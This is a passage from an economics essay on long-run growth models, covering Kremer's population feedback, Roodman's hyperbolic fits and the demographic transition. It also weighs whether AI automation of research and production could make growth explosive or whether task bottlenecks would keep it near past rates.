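and output per person is A(T/N)^γ. If population grows until this falls back to subsistence, N is proportional to A^(1/γ). With γ at one third, which Kremer considered a generous estimate, doubling the level of technology allows eight times as many people to live on the same land.

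If a constant share of people look for ideas, research effort L is proportional to A^θ, with θ equal to 1/γ. (Agrawal and colleagues' θ, for how well researchers search, is unrelated.) Putting this into the ideas production function, and folding the constants into k, gives

dA/dt = k A^(1+λθ−β)

Growth is hyperbolic when λθ is greater than β. In Kremer's simplest case, λ is 1, β is zero and θ is 3, so the exponent on A is 4 and each doubling of technology takes an eighth as long as the one before.

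If β is 3, as in estimates for the modern American economy, a θ of 3 would produce only exponential growth. But farmers also use capital, such as tools and animals, which can increase along with output. When capital is included, γ is the share of land alone, for which Kremer gives 0.1 as an example. θ is then 10, so growth accelerates even if ideas were as hard to find in the past as they are now.

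Kremer also estimated λ and β by combining the old record with modern growth. He assumed that TFP grows by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent, and got a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. So r is 2, several times the one third that Charles Jones uses. Much of the difference arises because Kremer measured research effort by population, which grew far more slowly than the number of researchers.

If the number of inventors had stayed constant, the exponent on A would have to be about 4 to explain the acceleration of technology. With that exponent, technology should have grown eight times as fast after it roughly doubled in the decades following the Second World War, but it did not.

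### Richer people, fewer children

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and extended it to predict, presumably in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population has since fallen below that curve. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Kremer's fuller model includes such a turn. People can have only so many children, however good their technology, so once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up and income per person rises. Rising income at first lets more children survive, but at higher incomes parents' time becomes more valuable and education matters more, so they have fewer children and spend more on each. This change is called the demographic transition. Worldwide, births per woman fell from about 5 in the early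 1950s to 2.5 in 2015–2020.

In the formula, the transition reduces θ to about zero, leaving an exponent of 1 − β. Any β above zero then rules out acceleration. If research effort keeps growing for other reasons, technology growth settles at the semi-endogenous rate λn/β; otherwise, it fades.

In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson uses this account to explain how growth could accelerate for millennia and then hold steady for a century. He gave semi-endogenous models about a 75 percent chance of being the right explanation for the steady period.

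The timing roughly fits the idea that falling birth rates ended the acceleration. In the richest countries, income growth stopped accelerating around 1900, soon after birth rates began to fall around 1880. World output kept accelerating until about 1960, shortly before world population growth peaked. But children take two decades to become researchers, so fewer births can't explain an immediate slowdown in ideas. American population growth also fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s without a matching fall in income growth. Charles Jones's explanation relies on a rising share of people working in research.

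### Fitting world output

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) applies a similar equation to gross world product, the total output of all countries. The series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Apart from a small constant term for depreciation, the growth rate of output Y is proportional to Y^B. This is the one-exponent growth equation with p equal to 1 + B, so growth is hyperbolic whenever B is above zero.

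Roodman also included random shocks whose effects carry forward, so that a plague or an early invention can shift later history by centuries. The preferred estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. The median history simulated from 2019 reached infinite output in 2047.

Roodman read the infinity as a sign that an economy whose inputs all feed one another is unstable, not as a literal prediction. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skill and technology, and produces one unit of output. If reinvestment doubles every input in a generation, output rises fourfold, because twice the workers and equipment also use technology that is twice as good. Four times the output then allows four times the investment, which triples the inputs and raises output ninefold. In another simulation, growth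 used up natural resources and the explosion turned into a collapse.

In the companion essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) compared output at each date with simulations from a version of the model fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated histories, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. A single smooth curve therefore fits neither the Industrial Revolution nor the steady growth that followed.

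The fit also suggests another possible reason why acceleration ended, which is that ideas became much harder to find. If we measure research effort as spending at constant prices, Roodman's estimate implies a β of about 0.8 over the last 12,000 years. The same measure gives 4.0 for the United States since 1930.

Davidson concluded that the demographic transition mattered more than this. In several growth models, output would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still risen with it, despite the steeper β. The formula supports him if land's share is small. A β of 4 still gives hyperbolic growth if θ is 10, but not if θ is 3. Land matters much less to a modern economy than to a farming one, so the larger θ seems closer for the twentieth century. But nobody has observed a rich country whose population kept rising with income.

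### How much of the record is measurement

The ancient data may be too weak to support any of these curves. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence for a long hyperbolic trend and judged most of the premodern figures extremely unreliable.

Whether population growth appears to have accelerated can depend on the estimate for a single year. Kremer's main source puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. These figures imply that growth rose from 0.037 percent a year before AD 1 to 0.061 percent between AD 1 and 1500. John Durand's estimates, which Kremer prints in an appendix, have midpoints of 300 million for AD 1 and 510 million for 1500. With the same starting population, they imply that growth fell from 0.043 to 0.035 percent a year.

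Roodman tested how errors in the old figures would affect B by raising or lowering them all together, changing the oldest the most. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This suggests that a general bias in the figures would not change B much, but the test doesn't cover errors that vary between dates, such as one figure being too low and the next too high.

Even in Kremer's data, growth did not rise steadily. Population grew from 50 million to 200 million between 1000 BC and AD 600, but its growth rate fell from 0.14 to 0.05 percent a year. In regressions that weight every period equally, the link between population and growth stops being statistically significant when the Roman Empire begins to decline, and it weakens again with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Kremer preferred to give long periods more weight because shocks average out over them, and with those weights the link holds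 at every date after 4000 BC.

The long-run fits rely on overlapping data, so they are not independent. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also found growth rising roughly in line with the size of the economy, but it used a series that the economist Brad De Long built starting from Kremer's population figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) adds that Angus Maddison, whose income estimates Roodman used, relied heavily on Kremer's main source for the years before 1500.

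That growth accelerated overall is much more certain than the shape of the acceleration. The economist Benjamin Jones cites a 1997 argument by Lant Pritchett in his review of Davidson's report, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. American income per person is now about 100 times what people need to survive. At 2 percent a year, incomes multiply by 100 in about 230 years, so if growth had been that fast for much longer, earlier Americans would have been too poor to live.

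### A curve or a few jumps

The growth rate could have been close to zero for most of history and then jumped once. Garfinkel thinks a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth does. Hanson's 2008 forecast used a version with several jumps, from hunting to farming to industry.

Roodman replied under Garfinkel's essay that much of the criticism addresses Kremer's value for B, exactly 1, even though any B above zero leads to a singularity. He is right about the mathematics, but fitting a single curve to a one-off jump can also produce a positive B. Kremer's statistical tests don't settle the matter, because he found no break in 1800 with the full data and his preferred weights, but did find one when he left out the years after 1960.

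Many economic historians attribute the jump in growth to institutions, such as secure property rights and limits on the power of rulers in Britain after 1688. China had about 225 million people in 1750 and all of Europe had 140 million, so the number of inventors doesn't explain why industry began in Britain. Kremer's model predicts that world technology advances faster as world population grows. It isn't meant to explain where industry began, because ideas cross borders. It represents institutions as changes in each inventor's productivity.

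If those changes were temporary and unrelated to population, they would average out over thousands of years, but a lasting improvement in institutions around 1800 would not. Such an improvement could have raised growth once without causing further increases. The two explanations can also be combined, since a larger population gives a society with good institutions more ideas to use. The isolated regions are some evidence that population mattered long before 1800, though they can't show how much it contributed to the later jump in growth.

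### Could growth rise tenfold again?

Davidson noted that world growth had risen from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, and argued that another tenfold rise, to 30 percent, should not be dismissed as unprecedented. Benjamin Jones accepted that growth had accelerated but objected to using the ratio, which depends on the estimate of early growth. The rise was a hundredfold if early growth was 0.03 percent, and infinite if it was zero. The record reliably shows an increase of about 3 percentage points. Growth of 30 percent would make people roughly a thousand times richer in a little over 25 years, which Jones found very hard to imagine.

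In reply, Davidson agreed that the ratio was fragile and said he would rely on it less. But he imagined two economists in 1600, when growth had risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. One says, correctly as it turned out, that 3 percent is possible, and the other answers that history shows an increase of only 0.3 points. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, so that nobody could get an enormous ratio by choosing a stagnant century.

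Davidson's example is a reason not to dismiss 30 percent growth out of hand, though it was chosen with hindsight. An economist who made the same argument in 1900 would not yet have been proved right. Jones later said that a decade of 30 percent growth was more plausible than a sustained run of it. The size of past jumps gives little guidance on whether another will come, so the case for one has to rest on a mechanism.

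In Davidson's mechanism, AI labour replaces population, which would raise θ again because output can pay for more machines. If Kremer's account is even roughly right, loops between ideas and the number of people looking for them have accelerated growth before, and steady growth is not a general law. But the inventors in that record were all human, so we can't use it to estimate λ or β for research done by machines, or how quickly extra output would turn into more machines.

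## The case that automated research makes growth accelerate

In the semi-endogenous model, growth stays steady because research depends on people, and richer people don't have more children. But a richer economy buys more machines, so if machines can do research, higher output again leads to more research, as it did when better harvests fed more inventors.

Economists call an input accumulable if investing output can increase it. Coefficient Giving observes that labour, capital and technology were all accumulable over the past 10,000 years, until the demographic transition, when labour stopped being so. AI that can replace workers would make labour accumulable again. Those who expect growth to accelerate can therefore keep the equations that explain steady growth and change only the assumption about where researchers come from.

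### Research done by software

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. Let C be the computing power that runs them and A the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power. Research effort is then

L = CA

If a new version needs half as much computing power for the same work, a data centre can run twice as many copies. Putting this into the ideas production function gives

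dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With the hardware fixed, this is the one-exponent growth equation, which has the same form as the farming version but with extra copies in place of extra people. Progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

If λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, efficiency would reach infinity in 3.4 years with a β of 0.5, while ten doublings would take 1,023 years with a β of 2.

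A self-sustaining acceleration with fixed hardware is called a software intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, where Tom Davidson works, argues that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. That would put r above 1. The first AI systems able to take over AI development might then produce far more advanced ones within months.

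If r is below 1, automation still speeds up progress as long as people keep adding hardware. When computing power grows at a constant rate c, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at λc/(β−λ). With λ = 1 and β = 2, software efficiency grows as fast as computing power. Human researchers whose numbers grew at the same rate c would improve it half as fast.

The derivation assumes that doubling the number of copies doubles research effort. Better software may also make each copy smarter, which would strengthen the loop, but researchers also need computing power for experiments, which would weaken it. The prediction of infinite progress also depends on the equation's power-law form. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that in such models diminishing returns can slow progress but never stop it, however advanced the technology becomes.

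### Two technologies that help each other

AI could also design computer chips, and better chips would run more AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. The model has a technological loop, in which better AI does more research, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

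Software and hardware progress can reinforce each other. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, with a fixed budget for chips. Research effort in each field is proportional to software efficiency times computing power per dollar. Let λ be 1 and β be 1.5 in both fields. If only software improves, each doubling of its efficiency doubles research effort, but maintaining the same rate of progress requires 2.8 times the effort, so progress slows. The same is true if only hardware improves. If both double, research effort quadruples, which is more than the 2.8-fold increase each field needs, so progress in both speeds up.

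The two fields each have an r of two thirds, which adds up to 1.33. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) adds up values of r in the same way and also considers a third loop, in which robots build chip factories. It puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for chip production. It puts the chance for all three together at 90 percent. These are rough judgements, and they leave out any decision by people to slow progress down.

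### How much automation it takes

Davidson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole economy in which AI does only some of the work. Workers' tasks fall into four areas: producing goods and services, software research, hardware research, and research on everything else. For each area, let f be the share of its tasks that AI has taken over.

Suppose the number of people stays constant, AI labour grows at rate x, and AI does a fraction f of the tasks in an area. The total work done there then grows at rate fx. For example, if AI does 20 percent of the tasks and AI labour grows by 10 percent, total work grows by 2 percent. Substituting fx for n in the semi-endogenous formula g = λn/β, with λ = 1, gives a growth rate of fx/β for each technology.

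Output grows in two ways. AI labour adds fx directly, and general technology adds one and a half times its own growth rate, because some of the extra output becomes capital (with capital's exponent at one third). AI labour itself grows when software improves, when hardware improves, and when higher output pays for more chips. Adding these three rates and dividing by x gives the condition for explosive growth:

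f(output) + f(software)/β(software) + f(hardware)/β(hardware) + 1.5 f(general)/β(general) > 1

If the sum is below 1, the loops amplify growth but can't sustain it. If it is above 1, each round of investment in AI returns more than the last. The values of β for hardware and for the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues' work on research productivity.

| Area | β | Contribution to the sum if AI does all the tasks |
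|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | – | 1 |
| Software research | about 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.48 |
| All four | | 7.48 |

For growth to accelerate, AI has to take over more than 1/7.48, or 13 percent, of tasks if it takes over the same share everywhere. The threshold is 1/6, or 17 percent, if it takes over only software and hardware research, and 20 percent for hardware research alone. Fully automating software research alone brings the sum to exactly 1, so a small difference in β determines whether progress accelerates or fades.

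Hardware accounts for two thirds of the total, so the 13 percent threshold depends mostly on Moore's Law continuing to respond to research as it has since the 1970s. Forethought makes several rough adjustments, including one for the easiest improvements running out, that lower r for chip technology from 5 to about 4. That would raise the threshold to 15 percent. Physical limits on present chip designs could lower r further, and if improving chips became as hard as improving software, the threshold would be 29 percent. Doubling the β for software raises the threshold only from 13 to 14 percent, but this β determines whether software research alone could cause an explosion.

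As automation spreads, growth rises slowly at first and then very quickly. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson and colleagues write that automating 8 percent of tasks doubles long-run growth. The sum works roughly like the share of each round's gains that returns in the next round. If the sum is 0.5, the rounds add up to twice the initial effect, and if it is 0.9, they add up to ten times that effect.

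The low thresholds also depend on how the model combines human and machine work. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which 1 percent more AI labour adds the same percentage to output however much AI labour there already is. Tasks left to people therefore cannot become bottlenecks in the model.

The model also implies that automating 13 percent of workers' tasks would cut labour's share of income from two thirds to 58 percent. Past automation doesn't fit this prediction well. Tractors, looms and calculators took over a lot of work, yet Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, count a roughly constant labour share among the best-established facts of industrial growth. New tasks for workers may explain some of the difference, but the model doesn't include them.

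### A singularity in six years

In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else. The sum is then about 1.32, and the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years.

A sum above 1 doesn't guarantee such an early date, because the date also depends on the initial growth rate. In the one-exponent equation, the time to infinity is 1/((p−1)g₀), where g₀ is that rate. With p at 1.3, a quantity that starts out growing by 2 percent a year takes about 170 years to reach infinity, while one that starts out tripling every year takes three years. The simulation follows recent trends in AI, which are much closer to the second case. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen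 by about two thirds a year since 2012.

The six-year figure therefore depends on AI having already taken over all software research, on its progress starting at this pace, and on human tasks never holding back the rest. The column notes that an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to explode. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe another model, which combines AI development with the wider economy. It also produced surges in growth more easily than they had expected.

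### How strong the software loop is in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the feedback loop in which better software makes AI more capable and more capable AI contributes to research. The loop's strength is the product of three numbers, and progress keeps accelerating on its own if that product is above 1.

The first number is r, taken as 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a model's ability improves as it becomes more efficient. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates AI models, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The third is how much a one-point gain on the index raises the productivity of AI research. The product of the three numbers exceeds 1 only if this productivity gain is at least 15 percent.

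Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work to estimate that it has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, so the loop amplifies progress without sustaining it. They call the calculation very rough and see signs that the loop is getting stronger. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. More use of AI strengthens the loop, but it also means research inputs have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the estimate of r.

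Software progress can accelerate without economic growth accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI keeps getting better at the skills that improve algorithms, such as coding and optimisation, but not at most of the work that people pay for.

### Automating research or automating production

In a survey of growth models with AI, Trammell and Korinek found that automating production affects growth more reliably than automating research, which is where forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually begin. If machines can do all production work, including building more machines, output becomes proportional to capital, as in the AK model. Growth is then exponential even if technology does not improve, and it accelerates if technology improves at a constant rate.

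Scarce natural resources would limit this, but perhaps not by much. If land and other resources account for 5 percent of production and machines for the other 95 percent, improving technology makes output grow 1/(1−0.95) = 20 times as fast as total factor productivity. In today's economy, where capital's exponent in the production function is one third, the multiple is 1.5. Technical progress of 1 percent a year would therefore raise output by 20 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent.

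Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive a condition that covers both kinds of automation. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when all accumulable inputs to production rise by 1 percent. Capital grows with output, so if Y = AK^d, output ends up proportional to A^(1/(1−d)). If research effort also grows with output, the ideas production function becomes

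dA/dt = δ A^(1 + λ/(1−d) − β)

and growth is hyperbolic when λ/(1−d) is greater than β, which is the same as

r + d > 1

Their figure for r in the American economy is 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues. If AI does all the research but people still do the production work, d is one third and the sum of r and d is 0.65, too low for growth to explode. If machines also do the production work, d is close to 1 and growth explodes. The threshold for d is 0.68, so growth could explode even if doubling all accumulable inputs fell well short of doubling output. This is the strongest version of the argument, because it uses the same pessimistic estimate of r that explains why growth slows when the number of researchers stops rising.

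With r at one third, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research but not production would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Growth could be much faster during the transition. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, they estimate, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. If research effort kept growing at that pace, technology would eventually grow about 30 percent a year, again with r at one third. This could last only until chips took up a large part of output, but the United States currently spends less than 2 percent of its GDP on information-processing equipment.

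The value of r might also change when machines do the research. Human researchers communicate slowly, so a larger AI system that processes more information as a single unit might raise λ. A growing human research staff also has to take in less able people, while an AI company can copy its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that r would be three fifths instead of one third without this decline in ability. But research may need data that only comes from making and using things, in which case even a million virtual researchers would soon have to wait for a much slower economy to produce it.

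In the second-wave theories, automating research alone may not make growth keep accelerating. If there is a maximum speed at which any number of researchers can improve technology, adding machine researchers only brings growth closer to that maximum. Faster innovation can also reduce the incentive to innovate, because a new product earns less if a better one replaces it within months. Neither limit prevents automated production from raising growth, since machines that build machines would do so even at the present rate of technical progress.

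### Workers made of chips

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if output rises by at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate. Besides increasing returns, they give two reasons to expect explosive growth from AI that can do most human work.

One argument is that companies could build AI workers quickly. Even with no technical progress, an economy like that of the United States would grow by 30 percent a year if it had a saving rate of 20 percent and spent part of its savings on AI workers at $15,000 each. Erdil and Besiroglu derived this price from the cost of chips and a common estimate of how much computation the human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much computation as that estimate, growth would be only 6 percent.

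However, the price looks too low. It is the cost of a chip divided by all the work the chip does in three years, so it covers one year of a worker's labor, but the model treats it as the price of a worker who lasts. By the review's figures, $60,000 buys and powers a chip that can do the work of 1.6 workers for three years, or about $37,500 per worker. Growth is then 16 percent a year, before subtracting for chips that wear out. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would offset the higher price in three to four years, but not the wear. This argument shows that growth could be several times faster than today, but reaching 30 percent requires cheaper hardware or more saving.

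Their other reason is that automation could cause a large one-off rise in output. How large depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If AI does a share of tasks almost for free and people move to the remaining share u, output rises by a factor of

(1/u)^(1/(1−σ))

when σ is below 1. With people doing 10 percent of tasks and σ at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. That would mean growth of more than 30 percent a year if it took less than about 17 years. But the formula assumes practically unlimited machine work on the automated tasks, and by Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-level workers.

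### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated the chance that each of nine objections would prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33 percent |
| Land, energy or slow investment limits output | 10–33 percent |
| Automation spreads slowly | 10–33 percent |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33 percent |
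| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33 percent |
| Research gets harder than expected | 1–10 percent |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | 1–10 percent |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10 percent |
| Physics sets a limit | 1–10 percent |

On regulation, they point to Britain's attempt from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Both left anyway, and Parliament repealed the laws. Governments might try harder with AI, whose large data centres are easier to find than smuggled blueprints, but better software would gradually let smaller ones do the same work. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land, so even if land use had to rise in proportion to output, there would be room for about 16 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

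Electricity, computers and the internet left American growth at about 2 percent a year, so the objection from earlier technologies deserves more weight than the table gives it. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of these technologies made it possible to accumulate labour, the most important input to production. This is a good answer for AI that can do nearly everything a worker does. AI that does half of a worker's tasks would be more like electricity, and its effect on growth would depend on how much the remaining tasks hold back output.

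Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and that a probability below 20 percent would be unreasonable. The table alone would suggest lower odds. If the objections were independent, and each of the first five had a 20 percent chance of succeeding and each of the other four a 5 percent chance, the probability that all nine fail would be only 27 percent. Their estimate is higher because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together. If AI is very good at solving problems, it should help people get around several obstacles at once. Several of the objections also depend on σ, and these all fail if machines can easily make up for the tasks that only people can do.

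## The case that bottlenecks keep growth close to its past rate

The low thresholds for explosive growth come from a model in which 1 percent more machine work always adds the same percentage to output. If production works more like a chain, the slowest tasks limit output, and speeding up the others adds less and less to it. Economists call these slow tasks weak links. They limit growth when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1.

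Michael Kremer, who also studied the long population record, built a model of this kind in 1993. He drew part of his inspiration from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whose rubber O-ring seals turned brittle in record cold. The managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* concludes in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) that economic growth will depend less on how fast AI improves than on whatever else production needs.

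Computers are the best evidence that bottlenecks keep growth close to its past rate. Jones notes in an essay that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Productivity is still limited by the work that people have to do themselves, such as deciding which matrix to invert before a computer inverts it almost instantly.

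### Baumol's effect

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving ones take up more of people's spending. His example of a slowly improving industry was a string quartet, which still needs four players.

Dominic Coey (2025) explains the effect with an economy that makes only houses and code, which people want in equal amounts. Half the workers build houses and half write code. If programmers become 10 percent more productive every year and builders never improve, the economy grows by about 5 percent a year at first. After 24 years, programmers are nearly ten times as productive, but about ten of every eleven workers are now builders, and growth is down to 0.9 percent. Output can never quite double, however productive the programmers become, because even moving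 every worker to houses would only double the number built.

Real goods are easier to substitute than this, but the pattern appears in American data on computers. The share of business income going to owners of information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Businesses use far more computing power than they did then, but its price has fallen faster than their use of it has grown, as happens when σ is below 1.

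### Steady growth from continual automation

Machines have been taking over work since the Industrial Revolution, and a theory of automation has to explain why growth did not rise as a result. In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, automation raises growth because each task that machines take over raises capital's exponent α, and output per worker grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as TFP. With TFP growing by 1 percent a year, a rise in α from one third to two thirds would double growth from 1.5 to 3 percent. Neither growth nor capital's share of income rose like that in the twentieth century.

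Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, kept Zeira's tasks but made them hard to substitute. Let u be the share of tasks that people still do. When machines take over a task, the workers move to the tasks that remain, so each of those gets more labour. The effect is the same as if the number of workers had been multiplied by

u^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, halving the share of human tasks has the same effect as quadrupling the workforce. But the existing machines are then spread over more tasks, so each task gets less capital.

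Suppose machines take over a constant fraction q of the remaining tasks every year. Once the economy has settled down, output per person grows at the rate

q/(1−σ)

If q is 1 percent and σ is 0.5, growth is 2 percent a year without any other technical progress. If people did every task at the start, they would do 22 percent of them after 150 years. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's example, capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at about one third. Workers keep the other two thirds even as their share of tasks shrinks towards zero, because those tasks are the scarce ones. More automation raises capital's share and cheaper machine output lowers it, and these effects roughly cancel out.

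This offers a new explanation for steady American growth, in which automation drives growth and Baumol's effect keeps it from speeding up. But growth is constant only because the pace of automation, q, is constant. If AI raised q from 1 to 2 percent, growth would double. Aghion, Jones and Jones take q as given and acknowledge that economists don't yet know how to model it.

Similar arithmetic applies to research. If machines take over a fraction q of the remaining research tasks each year, effective research effort grows at n + q/(1−σ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, and technology grows at r times that rate. With r at one third, n and q at 1 percent and σ at 0.5, technology grows by 1 percent a year. If automation stops while people still do some of the research, it will have raised research effort only once, and growth falls back to the semi-endogenous rate.

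Growth in the model can also explode. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe the condition for this as full automation of both goods and ideas. In that case d is 1, so r + d > 1 for any positive r. The last few percent of tasks to be automated can therefore matter more in the end than all the others.

### What a free task is worth

A simpler calculation shows how much weak links hold back the gains at any one time. Suppose AI makes some task free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. Write s for the share of output that people now pay for it. The task drops out as a constraint, and output rises by the factor

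(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. If σ is 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent. An unlimited supply of a task that accounts for 90 percent of output would raise output tenfold.

| Share of output that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
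| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

At σ = 1 the gain is infinite for any task, however small, and Jones and Tonetti take this as a reason to think σ must be lower. They use 0.3, which is also the average in a survey of estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model these estimates are upper limits on σ, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks, so capital replaces labour more easily than one task replaces another.

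Jones and Tonetti use the second row of the table to represent all work that people could do remotely on a computer. They assume this work earns half of all wages, or about a third of output, and find that an unlimited amount of it would make the economy less than 20 percent larger. Conversable Economist reports a similar figure from Jones's essay, a 19 percent gain if AI replaces half of all economic inputs, which matches the third row with σ at 0.2.

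These gains are small partly because the formula treats displaced workers as idle. If half the workforce, measured by pay, moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain from free office work would be about 48 percent instead of 19. If people and capital can both move, the exponent becomes −1/(1−σ), as in the estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu in which output rises a hundredfold. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so the 19 percent figure is better for the first years and the 48 percent figure for later ones. But even a 48 percent rise, spread over 20 years, would add only 2 percentage points to annual growth.

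### Machines improve faster than people

The formula gives the gain from one round of automation. Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation contributed to growth in the past. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, a firm switches when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the speed of machines. TFP growth is therefore

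baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

where the baseline combines the rate at which people get better at their tasks with everything unrelated to automation.

To separate the two terms, they needed to know the share of tasks that machines had taken over, which no statistical office measures. They had ChatGPT list the tasks essential to each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. For American business as a whole, the automated share comes to 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

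With σ at 0.3, that pace of automation adds 2.4 percentage points a year to the effective supply of labour. Measured growth is only 2.3 points, so the baseline is at most −0.1. Since TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital received 35 percent of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people. The calculation assumes that firms first automate tasks with above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

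The official statistics already exclude the effect of more schooling, which makes a baseline near zero more plausible. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a college graduate today would be little better than one from 1950 at inverting matrices without a computer. The model also explains why capital seems to have become about 1 percent less productive each year since 1950. This happened even though machines improved, because firms spread them over more and more tasks.

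They then calculated that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and growth would have depended on the tasks left to people.

| Sector | Automation stops in | Machines' lead over people, points a year | TFP growth lost |
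|---|---|---|---|
| All private business | 1950 | 3.6 | 87 percent |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.2 | 28 percent |
| Computers | 1987 | 9.5 | 20 percent |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 5.5 | 57 percent |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 8.5 | 50 percent |
| Software | 1987 | 3.8 | 50 percent |

The figures in the last two columns are lower bounds, and they depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of automation. If the true pace of automation was half the estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in business as a whole falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered much. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results, and the main figures had changed by the March version. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss for all business is 57 percent. The evidence is consistent with growth having come from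 moving tasks to fast-improving machines, but it doesn't yet measure the effect with any precision.

### Forecasts to 2040 and 2060

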